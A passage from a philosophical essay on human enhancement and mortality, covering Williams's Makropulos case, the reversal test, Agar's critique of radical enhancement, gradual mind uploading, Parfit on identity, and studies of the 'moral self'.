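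Sotala's order of severity is therefore almost the reverse of the order in which these limits matter for their own sake. Copying should most worry someone who fears replicators, but merging is the greater threat to someone who values friendship for its own sake, because it could end friendship even in a world at peace.

### Would an endless life be boring?

Philosophers have often defended mortality, which is not on Sotala's list. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams discussed a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father tested an elixir of life on her. She is 342 years old and stopped ageing at 42. Nothing gives her joy any more, and she is cold towards everyone. In the end she refuses another dose and dies.

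Williams thought that anyone in her position would end up the same way. He distinguished desires that give someone a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up, from desires she has only because she expects to go on living, such as wanting to avoid hunger and pain. He called the first kind "categorical" and argued that an endless life would use them up. If Elina's character stays the same, everything meaningful that could happen to someone like her will eventually have happened. If her character keeps changing so that new things interest her, it is unclear why she should now want that future, since it may have nothing to do with her present aims.

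Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, describes the philosopher Richard Momeyer's reply to Williams. Momeyer argues that the world is so varied that nobody need run out of new experiences. He adds that repetition does not always bore people, because appetites such as those for food and sex renew themselves, and that there is no reason to assume these drives would weaken. The point about appetites is true, since people still want breakfast after eating it thousands of times. But wanting breakfast is an odd reason to go on living, so Williams could accept the point and still say that Elina had run out of categorical desires. The variety of the world is a better answer to him, at least for people who remain curious. Blackford also mentions the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's suggestion that Williams's fear of boredom may reflect his temperament more than the nature of immortality.

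Gorman concludes that even the best version of Williams's argument supports only the weaker claim that, although some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This is a strong argument against an immortality that one could never give up, but a weak one against ending ageing. As Bostrom (2008) points out in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, someone able to stay healthy for centuries could also be able to die at any age they chose. Elina was able to end her life by no longer taking the elixir, so her story is a good reason to want the option of dying, but not to want a fixed lifespan.

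The philosopher Samuel Scheffler believes that people should embrace mortality because human values took shape in lives that have stages and an end, where choosing one thing means giving up another. Niko Kolodny asked in reply why we should not "chafe at being confined to the merely human". A life without death might not be a human life, but someone could still reasonably prefer it. Immortal people would also still face hard choices, because some events happen only once. A parent who is away when their daughter turns five misses that birthday, however long they live.

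### The reversal test

Many people who have doubts about immortality also have doubts about modest increases in lifespan. Even if people would be bored after three centuries, that is a poor argument for dying at eighty. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check whether such doubts rest on reasons or only on familiarity with current lifespans.

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of customers with the better service wanted to keep it, and only 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with the worse service, 58 per cent wanted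 to keep it, and only 6 per cent chose the better one.

Someone who thinks that adding ten healthy years to everybody's life would make the world worse should consider whether taking ten years away would make it better. If they think that would also make it worse, they are claiming that the present lifespan is better than those slightly above and below it. That could be true, but it needs an explanation, since nobody chose the present lifespan for its merits. The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to facing this challenge. It worried about much longer lives, said that it would not favour shorter ones, and denied that the present average was ideal, but it did not pursue the question further.

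One possible explanation is that evolution has already found the best value, as it may have done for the size of the heart relative to the body. This doesn't work for lifespan because, as Blackford notes, natural selection hardly acts on bodies that have finished reproducing, so physical decline in old age is a side effect of evolution and not an adaptation. Another explanation is the disruption that change would cause. Pensions and careers are designed around lives of roughly the present length, but a society would have to redesign them only once, while every later generation would benefit from the extra years. Longer lives would also bring lasting risks, such as dictators living longer, but shortening everyone's life would be a poor way to deal with them.

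Bostrom and Ord add a second step that weighs all these drawbacks together. Suppose that pollution is about to shorten lives by ten years, and that a drug which slows ageing would exactly cancel the damage. Nearly everyone would want the drug. Many years later the pollution clears, and people will live ten years longer than before unless somebody intervenes. Anyone who thinks people should not take up heavy smoking to bring the lifespan back to what it was has accepted the longer lifespan with all its drawbacks. It is then hard to see why they should refuse the same drug in a world that was never polluted.

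The test does not favour every change. Making everyone four inches taller would have no obvious benefit and would mean altering buildings, vehicles and clothes, so one can sensibly oppose it without wanting everyone to be shorter. The test also gives a less definite answer for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote, because the best value is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. It is therefore a good argument for ninety healthy years of life and a much weaker one for nine thousand. It is no objection to Williams, who thought that death tends to come either too early or too late and so did not claim that the present lifespan is best.

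Several of Sotala's limits are hard to test in this way because they are not matters of degree. People cannot copy their minds at all now, for example, so the number of copies cannot be reduced. Protective limits may also have thresholds. Halving or doubling the width of the sea between New Zealand and Australia would have made no difference to the kakapo, but narrowing it enough for rats to swim across would have been a disaster. Someone who opposes any copying of minds can appeal to a threshold of this kind without being biased.

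In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel denies that preferring the status quo is always irrational. On one view Nebel discusses, it is rational to be biased towards valuable things that already exist. Few parents would exchange their child for a more gifted one, and they aren't making a mistake. In the same way, someone might admit that posthumans would have better lives and still not want them to replace human beings. But that is a reason to keep what exists, whatever its limits. People who lived for two hundred years would have just as good a reason to keep that lifespan, so the argument does not show that an eighty-year lifespan is valuable in itself.

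### Courage, love and the possibility of loss

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers to make Odysseus immortal and ageless if he stays with her, but he chooses to go home to his mortal wife. Nussbaum discusses the story in *Transcending Humanity* (1990), where she argues that much of what people admire makes sense only for beings who can come to harm. Homer's gods cannot be fully courageous, because they cannot die and so cannot risk their lives for anyone. Nussbaum still recommends a kind of transcendence, which *Judaism and Theology in Martha Nussbaum's Ethics* (2003) describes as internal and always rooted in the human context. People can become braver or more perceptive in this way without trying to become another kind of being.

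She had made a related point in an earlier book, *The Fragility of Goodness*. *Friendship and Tragedy*, in First Things, explains her point that good character can make misfortune more likely, because courage, political commitment and love of friends lead good people into danger far more often than bad people.

Courage and love depend on vulnerability in different ways. Courage is valuable largely because of what it protects. We admire firefighters, but a city that eliminated fires would be better off even if it had fewer heroes. Love involves vulnerability more directly, because caring about a friend partly consists in being open to hurt when the friend suffers. A being that nothing could hurt would not, in this sense, care about anyone. The capacity to suffer loss is therefore a limit that forms part of many goods.

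Nussbaum's argument is a good reason not to eliminate grief, but it isn't a reason to refuse a longer life or a sharper mind. Bostrom replies to this sort of objection that a posthuman could be vulnerable, dependent and limited. Someone who expected to live for a thousand years, and had already loved the same friend for six hundred, would have more to lose than anyone now alive.

Nussbaum's theory of justice offers another way to decide which changes to humanity are acceptable. Her capabilities approach holds that a just society gives everyone real opportunities for central activities such as forming attachments, reasoning and playing. The article *human nature and the transhuman* (2023) proposes using this approach to limit how humanity may be transformed, so as to avoid relying on what the bioethicist Leon Kass calls "the wisdom of repugnance", which too easily becomes an excuse for prejudice.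 A list of capabilities would rule out a change that left people unable to form attachments, but it gives no obvious reason to object when someone gains new capabilities and loses none.

### Games and chosen obstacles

Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". On his account, every game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole, and rules that forbid the most efficient means of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there. Players accept the rules only because they make the game possible. The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes his remark that someone who breaks the rules cannot really win. A cheat can take the prize money, but that is a different goal from winning.

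The rules of a game are constitutive limits in their purest form, and people choose them. Suits argued that in a distant utopia where work had become unnecessary, people would have nothing left to do but play games. He defined prudence as giving up something good only when that is necessary to get something better, while trying to reduce such sacrifices to zero. Ideally, then, work would make itself unnecessary.

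The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) presents the philosopher Christopher Yorke's objection that Suits's utopia makes sense only if we have a clear idea of the games people would play there, and that we have none. This seems too strict, since nobody in 1800 could have described a video game. The blog also notes that in a society where no activity is necessary, every activity is in a sense a game. A person who built a house by hand when a machine could do it in an hour would be playing one, and we can clearly imagine that game.

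Bostrom returned to the problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where technology has solved all practical problems and lets people reshape their own minds, so that nearly every limit is optional. People without jobs could still exercise, learn languages and bring up children. Bostrom's deeper worry is that these activities would also lose their point if a pill could make people fit and an implant could teach them Greek. Part of his answer is that pleasure, beauty and absorbing activity do not need a further purpose. People could also adopt artificial purposes, as they do when they play games. Other purposes would come from traditions and from what people want of one another. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, a robot with a better voice cannot take his place. The mathematician with the redundant theorem might likewise find that her students still wanted to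 learn from her.

The answer also depends on how many goods resemble games. Bostrom contrasts an Olympic medal, whose value depends on how the athlete won it, with health, which is worth having whether it came from exercise or from a doctor. He thinks the benefits of posthuman capacities are mostly like health. If he is right, people would need chosen obstacles for some of the things they value, but not all.

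Chosen limits often work only if people cannot easily cancel them. A climber with a rescue drone at her shoulder is hardly risking her life. Today's climbers also choose to climb, but they cannot undo the choice halfway up. People with full control over their own minds could bind themselves too, for example by locking a setting for ten years. That would probably be enough for most goods that need a limit, but it would not be enough for goods that depend on real need. Rescuing someone from drowning is admirable, but it is closer to sport if both people arranged the danger and could have called it off.

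Protective limits cannot be optional. A man who vows never to copy himself keeps whatever he values about being one of a kind, but his vow doesn't stop his neighbours from copying themselves and may put him at a disadvantage against them. Our present inability to copy minds protects leisure and friendship because it binds everybody, including people who would like to be rid of it.

### Moderate and radical enhancement

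If chosen limits can preserve most constitutive goods, the case for staying within the human range needs a different argument. Bostrom thinks there are good reasons to leave that range. He considers three capacities that technology might raise far above the present human maximum: staying healthy and active, thinking, and responding emotionally to life and to other people. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them.

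Bostrom begins with what people already want. In one survey, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise, and no smoking, alcohol or stress. Bostrom suspects that people answered the first question with what sounded proper and the second more honestly. Another study asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much of their remaining time they would give up in return for excellent health, and about 41 per cent would not give up any. Musical people usually work harder at music than people with no ear for it, which suggests that a talent remains valuable as it grows. It would be odd if every improvement up to the level of today's best musician were worth having and the next one were worthless.

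The evidence about talent is weaker than it looks. As Bostrom admits, people may become good at music because they already cared so much about it. For capacities that nobody yet has, he relies again on his picture of a small human region inside a much larger space. This time he describes a tribe in a narrow valley whose sage has climbed the ridge and seen plains, forests and a sea. The tribe should expect some dangers there as well as riches, but Bostrom deliberately leaves risks and social effects out of his argument.

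In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), which Blackford discusses, the philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for humans. He rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels. Changing someone's genes so that they could compete with today's best athletes would be moderate, while letting them live much longer than Jeanne Calment, who died at 122, would be radical.

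Agar judges enhancements by human standards, not by how much capacity they add. Sprinting like a cheetah would add more speed than matching Usain Bolt, but it might be worth less to someone who loves running against other people. Blackford agrees that no values bind every possible being, but doubts that humans share enough values to settle the matter. Even if they do, the shared values may include wanting to escape human limits and need not include wanting to remain human.

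Agar worries that people who did not age would become terrified of accidents. A drive with a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens expected life by about 26 minutes for someone with 50 years left, but by almost nine hours for someone with 1,000 years left. People might be willing to lose 26 minutes for an evening at the cinema, but not nine hours. Aubrey de Grey, a well-known advocate of life extension, has admitted to a fear of driving. Blackford suggests that this fear may be a personal quirk, and ordinary experience supports him, since teenagers have more years to lose than their grandparents but don't seem to drive more carefully.

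Agar has a better argument about what he calls transformative change, which alters how a person evaluates their experiences and achievements. A woman who undergoes radical enhancement may be delighted with the result only because it gave her new standards, and by her old standards she may have made a terrible mistake. This weakens Bostrom's appeal to the people best placed to judge. A very old person's wish for another healthy year is good evidence that such years are worth having, because ageing did not produce the wish. A posthuman's contentment is weaker evidence that posthuman life is worth having if the enhancement also produced the contentment.

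Blackford replies that people often make transformative choices. They have children, join the army or train as doctors, knowing that they will come to care about different things, and most of them value being open to such changes. But a medical student can watch doctors at work and ask them whether they regret their choice, while someone considering radical enhancement can't do the same because nobody has yet undergone it. Blackford hopes that humanity will one day overcome many of its limits, but for this reason thinks it should do so through moderate enhancements, with chances to reconsider along the way.

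That route also exposes a weakness in Agar's boundary, which depends on what is possible for humans "currently". If each generation raised the maximum lifespan by 10 per cent, starting from Calment's 122 years, the maximum would pass 1,000 years in the twenty-third generation, even though no generation went far beyond the one before. If Agar instead fixed the boundary at what is possible today, he would have to explain why today's limits are the right ones, as the reversal test requires, and why people born in the twentieth generation should care about them.

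## Does changing step by step preserve what matters?

Agar's boundary does not rule out reaching radical enhancement through many moderate steps, and *Weak transhumanism* defends doing so. The LessWrong commenter who asked what was wrong with "gradually" becoming a jewelhead also assumed that slow change is safe. But the two stories behind that question fit that assumption poorly, because something is lost in each.

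### The jewel and the earring

The narrator of *Learning to Be Me* (Egan, 1995; first published in 1990) learns at six that he has a small dark jewel inside his skull. The jewel receives everything his senses receive. A device called the teacher monitors a sample of the brain's neurons, compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's, and rebuilds the jewel slightly whenever they differ. Most people "switch" in their early thirties, before the brain declines. Surgeons connect the jewel to the body, check for a week that its signals match the brain's, then scrape out the brain and replace it with a spongy substitute that cannot think.

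The narrator puts off the operation for years before booking it. Two months beforehand, he decides to order some apples and finds himself ordering pineapples instead. The teacher has broken down, and he realises that he is the jewel. He has never controlled the body, and his wishes matched its movements only because the teacher kept correcting him. If the surgeons notice the mismatch, they will correct him again, which he regards as murder, so he tries to imitate the brain and fails almost at once. Nobody intervenes. He concludes that the hospital would rather erase its records and destroy the brain, the only witness, which has been conscious but unable to move or speak for its last week.

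At fourteen, the narrator took comfort in the theory that a brain and a jewel that are perfectly synchronised are one person with a spare. The theory fails once the two diverge, because there are then two people and one of them dies. Egan leaves open whether an ordinary switch kills anyone. Daphne, the narrator's former wife, writes after her switch that she is exactly the person she has always been. But a jewel trained for decades to respond as she did would write the same letter whether or not she had survived.

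Scott Alexander's parable describes a different loss, because the earring pursues the wearer's own happiness and replaces only the wearer's decision-making. One reader compared this to asking a computer for every move in a chess game, which would be boring or cheating or both. Years later, a commenter on *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring* made the same comparison, saying that the champion Magnus Carlsen would win more games by copying a chess program but would play less chess.

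The essay argues that the wearer survives because someone whose neocortex has wasted away still has a coherent life with a family and plans, and the information that guides this life can only be in the earring. One commenter answered that a scientist who can predict an ant does not have a living ant inside her. *Sadly the whispering earring*, a LessWrong post, argues more simply that the jewel imitates the brain, whereas the earring chooses better than the brain would. The essay's defender replied that Ritalin also improves his decisions without making him somebody else. That is true, but someone on Ritalin still makes his own decisions, unlike an experienced wearer of the earring.

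### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Egan's surgeons remove a whole brain at once. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described a slower method in *Mind Children* (1988), in a passage that the critic Mark Gubrud quotes on The New Atlantis website. A robot surgeon studies a few neurons until a computer model can predict exactly when they will fire. The model then takes over their output. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so Moravec expected that "you should experience no difference". The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty. Moravec thought the person would survive because he believed that a person is a pattern and a process, and that the rest is "mere jelly".

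Gubrud objects that a person can fail to notice a change without surviving it. His example is a bomb that destroys a brain faster than the brain's signals travel, so the victim notices nothing. He adds that "pattern" is used here like "soul", as a name for something that leaves one body and enters another. The bomb example is a good answer to Moravec's wording, but Moravec's patient, unlike the bomb's victim, keeps talking to the surgeon throughout, and a critic has to explain what happens to the patient's consciousness during the procedure.

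Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, considers what would happen to consciousness if the brain's parts were replaced one by one with artificial parts that did exactly what the old ones did. It could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain throughout. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or some still smaller part, would have to take someone from full experience to none. If it faded, someone halfway through might see only in black and white and still sincerely describe a red sunset, because the parts that produce beliefs and speech would be working as before. Chalmers finds both hard to take seriously and concludes that consciousness would most probably remain. He assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that neurons do, and grants that this is a substantive claim.

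Nicholas Agar, who opposes radical enhancement, takes fading more seriously. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar 2011) describes someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies the names she has forgotten. She probably knows that she relies on it. A person with replaced neurons might not know that their mind was shrinking, since they would still perform every task and nothing would reveal the loss. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, and some brain injuries leave patients blind but convinced that they can see. But those patients walk into furniture, which reveals their mistake. Agar's argument requires an equally large error in someone whose behaviour never reveals it, which is harder to believe, though no experiment could rule it out.

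Even if the upload is conscious, it may not be the same person. An exact twin would have experiences just like mine, but I would not survive by having a twin. Chalmers therefore gives a separate argument about identity. Replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, and call the result after n months Dave(n). Then:

1. For every month, Dave(n+1) is the same person as Dave(n).
2. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C.
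3. So Dave(100), who has no biological brain left, is Dave.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must dispute the first premise. They could say that one month's replacement kills Dave, but Chalmers can divide that month into smaller steps until they have to say that replacing a single neuron is fatal. Brains lose neurons every day, so ordinary life would then seem to threaten our survival. Or they could say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave slowly dies. Chalmers replies that the normal turnover of matter in our brains might then be slowly killing us too.

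There is also an argument that a digital copy of a person is not that person. Suppose a scanner copies Dave without harming him, so that BioDave walks out of the clinic and DigiDave wakes up in a computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps his house and friends. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave's brain survives, it would be odd if destroying that brain turned him into Dave.

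Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive even a destructive scan, but he would hesitate to undergo one. He is much more confident about gradual uploading, which he calls the safest kind. One reason is that the person can stay awake throughout, so a single stream of consciousness connects the beginning with the end. Another is that each stage grows out of the one before, as when sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time, whereas a scan is more like building a second ship from the plans. Speed seems to matter little, since it is hard to see why someone who survives a replacement that takes months would not survive one that takes hours. But someone who believes that a person is a living organism should refuse gradual uploading too, however slow it is.

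The safest method may not become feasible first. Chalmers notes that many people expect destructive scanning, in which technicians freeze a brain and record it slice by slice, to be possible earlier. Neither method is close, since researchers have barely begun to map human brains, and implants like BrainGate read signals from neurons but do not take over their function.

### Is survival the right question?

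The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that arguments like those about Dave are about the wrong thing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he held that identity is not what matters. In one of the cases behind this view, as Chalmers summarises it, surgeons put the two halves of a man's brain into two different bodies, and both halves work well. The man cannot be identical to both of the resulting people, because they are not identical to each other, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Yet it would be strange to call the operation as bad as death, since he would have survived with either half alone. On this view, his psychological relation to each of them is what matters, and he can have that relation to two people at once.

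Dave could then ask how much of his memory, character and plans DigiDave has kept, rather than whether DigiDave is really him. This makes uploading less frightening, although it doesn't settle legal questions such as who owns Dave's house. It also makes gradual change less reassuring. Parfit distinguished direct psychological connections, such as remembering a conversation or acting on a decision, from continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of them. A woman of ninety may remember nothing of being five, but she remembers being fifty, at fifty she remembered being twenty, and at twenty she remembered being five. If continuity is enough, gradual change can go on for ever without losing what matters. But Parfit thought direct connections count as well, and if he was right, a long enough series of gradual changes can lose nearly all of what matters.

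Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one. In the 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, more than a third leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. Those who thought that identity depends on psychology favoured survival by 67 per cent to 22, while those who thought it depends on biology favoured death by 70 per cent to 12.

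People's views on uploading seem to depend partly on religion. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a survey of 1,007 people, moral approval of uploading was lowest among people who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered. Earlier research had found more approval among people who feared death. The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show that the beliefs caused the disapproval. We also can't infer from moral approval how many people would undergo the procedure. In Egan's story nearly everyone does so once their friends have, and Chalmers predicts that seeing friends and family behave normally after partial uploading would convince most people. That seems a good prediction of what people would believe, but normal behaviour is poor evidence of survival, since the friends would behave normally whether or not they had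 survived.

### Agar's wager

Agar thinks people should refuse to upload even if they find Chalmers's arguments fairly convincing. He treats the choice as a bet between the views of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects uploads to think, and the philosopher John Searle, who denies that computers can. Searle compares a computer to a man who answers questions in Chinese by following an English rule book, without understanding a word. Someone who uploads gains enormous powers if Kurzweil is right, but if Searle is right, they die and an unconscious machine takes their place. Someone who refuses stays alive either way and can still have the enhancements that leave the brain intact.

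Suppose, as Agar does, that someone gives Kurzweil an 80 per cent chance of being right. Let a life with modest enhancements be worth 1, death 0, and successful uploading U. Uploading is then the better bet only if

0.8 × U > 1, or U > 1.25.

The wager therefore depends on how much better a successful upload would be than the modest life. Agar thinks it would not be much better by the standards of the person choosing. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, modest enhancement would let people live long, healthy lives and learn languages easily, and few people have desires that only a vastly greater intelligence could satisfy.

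This is plausible when the chance of death is one in five. But Agar says a lower probability would also be enough, and at 1 per cent, uploading needs to be only about 1 per cent better than the alternative. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objects that a rule against doing anything that might entail death covers too many actions, such as crossing a road, to guide anyone. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to be fatal than Agar believes. Agar partly anticipates the first objection by conceding that a tiny probability might not be enough. He also makes an exception for the terminally ill, who have little to lose, though he expects medicine to cure ageing before anyone can upload. If it doesn't, most old people would eventually qualify.

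Agar's wager allows some gradual replacement. He would accept implants in peripheral parts of the mind, such as those that process vision, but would stop before replacing parts that seem essential to conscious thought. He places the point of no return where circuits replace neurons as the main basis of someone's psychology, and admits that this point may be vague.

Agar has another worry, which would remain even if we knew Searle was wrong. Radical enhancement might leave people able to protect their children and honour their ideals but take away their wish to do so. This could happen even if the process passed every test of identity. Agar suspects that most parents would find the prospect of no longer caring about their children as chilling as being unable to protect them.

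### Gandhi and the pills

Alexander describes how such a loss could happen with the person's agreement at every step. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, and he refuses. They then offer him the same amount to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be one of the most peaceful people alive and the money could save lives. He might sensibly decide to take five pills and stop. But after five pills he has only 95 per cent of his original pacifism, and 90 per cent doesn't sound so bad to him. If he keeps accepting a slightly more violent version of himself, he eventually kills people.

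If each pill removes 1 per cent of whatever reluctance remains, then after n pills

share remaining = 0.99^n.

| Pills | Reluctance remaining |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 459 | 1% |

If each pill instead removes 1 per cent of the original amount, nothing remains after 100.

Gandhi and Dave both go through a hundred steps of 1 per cent, but only Dave's steps support a conclusion about the end. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C, but this pattern doesn't hold for "is much like" or "is acceptable to". Gandhi can approve of his first successor, who approves of the second, and so on to a man Gandhi would have died to stop. Each pill changes Gandhi's character, while each replacement in Dave's brain is assumed to leave his exactly as it was. Real implants would probably fall somewhere in between. If each of a hundred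 replacements preserved 99.99 per cent of someone's character, 99 per cent would remain at the end, but if each preserved 99 per cent, only 37 per cent would remain, as with Gandhi.

Chalmers suggests that a person could also survive gradual enhancement into a wholly different kind of mind, as long as each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. He may be right about survival, but by this standard Gandhi would survive the whole course of pills, so we must want to preserve more than survival in this sense.

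The 37 per cent figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Character is not a single quantity, and a person who becomes harsher one year may soften the next. Small losses add up only if something keeps pushing in the same direction. In Gandhi's case, it is money. In a competitive economy, it could be the advantage people gain by giving up a little more leisure or affection than their rivals, and that pressure would continue after five steps.

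### Promises, trial periods and growing up

Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to commit to a limit before he takes the first pill. He could swear to stop at five, or give his most valued possessions to a friend with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, because it relies on an arbitrary point that everyone treats as special. Someone who is not taking the pills has to enforce the limit. Gandhi can ask a friend, but if a whole society takes the pills together, the people who are supposed to enforce the limit will want to move it too.

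A commitment can also protect the wrong values. In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian socialist who will inherit great estates plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) reverses the case: the young nobleman opposes socialism and binds himself to keep the land. He grows more generous with age, but his wife has promised not to let him give the land away, so the commitment stops him from acting on his improved values.

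Reversible steps avoid this problem because they let people change their minds. One reader of Alexander's parable proposed wearing the earring for only a day or two each week, and taking it off for a month if it ever gave advice with no plausible reason behind it. Another imagined glasses that made wise choices look attractive, so that salad tasted amazing and bad career moves came with an annoying voice. The glasses had a dial, and the wearer would choose each turn of it. That reader still worried that people could only find out whether to wear the glasses by putting them on.

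The worry is justified, because being able to go back is useless to someone who no longer wants to. A Gandhi with 60 per cent of his pacifism might well decline the antidote. It would be better if each change wore off by itself, so that the person with the original values had to decide whether to repeat it. The rule of wearing the earring only one or two days a week comes close to this. But it would not restore a part of the brain that had wasted away, and someone who takes the earring off for five days a week may lose their job to someone who never does.

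The most serious reply is that ordinary life also gradually turns people into someone their younger selves might have rejected. Egan's narrator reflects that his personality has changed utterly in two decades and that his earlier selves are as good as dead, yet this causes him only the slightest discomfort. Few six-year-olds would approve of becoming adults who sit and talk for hours when they could be climbing trees, but nobody thinks this makes growing up a disaster. So we cannot object to a gradual change only because the person at the start would have rejected the result.

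But growing up differs from taking the pills. Billions of people have done it, so parents know roughly what to expect, whereas nobody has seen where a long series of enhancements leads. Children also change partly because they learn things. A girl who stops teasing her brother because she has understood how much it hurts him could have explained her reason to her younger self. Gandhi learns nothing from a pill. Puberty also changes what people want without giving them reasons, and we accept that. Still, the role of learning in growing up suggests that we should ask of each step whether the person changed because they understood something or only because something altered them. Whether their earlier or later values should have the final say is a separate question.

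### Which changes seem to end a person?

Psychologists have tested how much values matter when people judge whether someone is still the same person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each participant read one version of the story, in which Jim's mind is unchanged or he loses either the ability to recognise objects, his memories of his own life, his desires or his moral conscience. They then rated whether the recipient is still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

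| What Jim loses | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| Recognition of objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his life | 3.7 |
| Desires | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of conscience took the average past the neutral point of 4. In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each removed one of 62 traits, and rated how much the person would change, from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, personality 52, desires 40, memories 39 and perception 38. Forgetting how to ride a bicycle was rated among the smallest changes. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, lists a successful replication by Feldman and Wong in 2025.

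These results fit Agar's fear about parents better than the philosophical tradition that ties identity to memory. People who think this way should worry more about many small changes to their conscience than about a faithful jewel. But the ratings don't show that anyone literally ceases to exist. Some participants may have meant only that the person had changed a lot, as when someone calls a friend "a different person" since the divorce but still expects that friend to repay a loan.

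Tobia found that the direction of a change also matters, as people were more inclined to see a break in identity when they disapproved of the change. He based one experiment on Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron rod through the brain in 1848 and became so unpleasant that people who knew him called him "no longer Gage". Tobia gave 140 people one of two stories, in which either a kind Phineas becomes cruel after the accident or a cruel Phineas becomes kind. On a scale from 1 (he is the same person) to 7 (the original Phineas no longer exists), the change for the worse averaged 3.26 and the change for the better 2.61. Another 140 people read one of two versions of the Russian nobleman story, and the averages were 3.63 when he lost his socialist ideals and 2.85 when he acquired them. The differences are modest, and all four averages are on the "same person" side of the scale.

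Tobia's participants were judging somebody else, and he notes that people may judge their own changes differently. People whose values have shifted gradually will usually assess the shift by the values they now hold, so it will tend to look like an improvement. If they judge themselves as the participants judged others, they would then feel that they had been themselves all along, however far they had moved from what they once cared about.

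## By whose values should distant descendants be judged?

People whose values have slowly shifted usually approve of where they ended up, and a whole civilisation might do the same. If selection left our descendants with no interest in music or friendship, they would probably miss these things no more than people today miss a dog's sense of smell. Someone alive now might still call that future a disaster. To decide between the two verdicts we need a standard, and writers on the subject have used at least five. According to these standards, a future is good to the extent that:

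1. people alive now would favour it if someone described it to them accurately (present values);
2. people alive now would favour it if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through as well as they would wish to (reflective values);
3. the beings who live in it favour it (descendants' values);
4. the genes and culture that produced us go on reproducing in it (evolutionary origins);
5. it is in fact good, whatever anyone thinks or would think on reflection (attitude-independent facts).

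Suppose our descendants give up music because it wastes energy, and don't mind. This is a loss by our present values. It is a loss by our reflective values only if we would still care about music after learning everything relevant. The descendants have lost nothing by their own values, and they have gained by the evolutionary standard if the energy goes into producing more descendants. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, everyone who has considered the question could be wrong.

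The choice of standard for judging distant descendants is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Hedonists and desire theorists disagree about what makes a life go well, and the metaethical question is what could make one of them right.

### What people want now, and what they would want on reflection

Judging distant descendants by present values needs the least theory. A commenter on Hanson's post *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* admitted that his values were an accident of his biology, time and place, "but so what". They were his, so he would apply them unchanged to distant futures, even though he knew that he would have different values if he lived there. This is consistent, just as a mother can love her child while knowing that she would have loved a different one if she had conceived a month later.

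Present people's values can be badly wrong. If distant descendants should be judged by them, a past slave-owning society would have been right to dread a future without slaves. Hanson raises the separate difficulty that people's values are detailed enough only for the situations they usually meet. Hanson thinks someone facing a choice drawn at random from all possible worlds would hardly know what to do and would react to superficial features. For example, few people have a settled opinion on whether a mind with forty bodies should get one vote or forty.

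The reflective standard is meant to correct both kinds of mistake. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* uses a version from the philosopher David Lewis, in which something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this theory, people may already value some posthuman experience that they cannot yet imagine, just as a child who has never heard music may already be disposed to love it. Posthuman life could then be good by the standards of people alive today.

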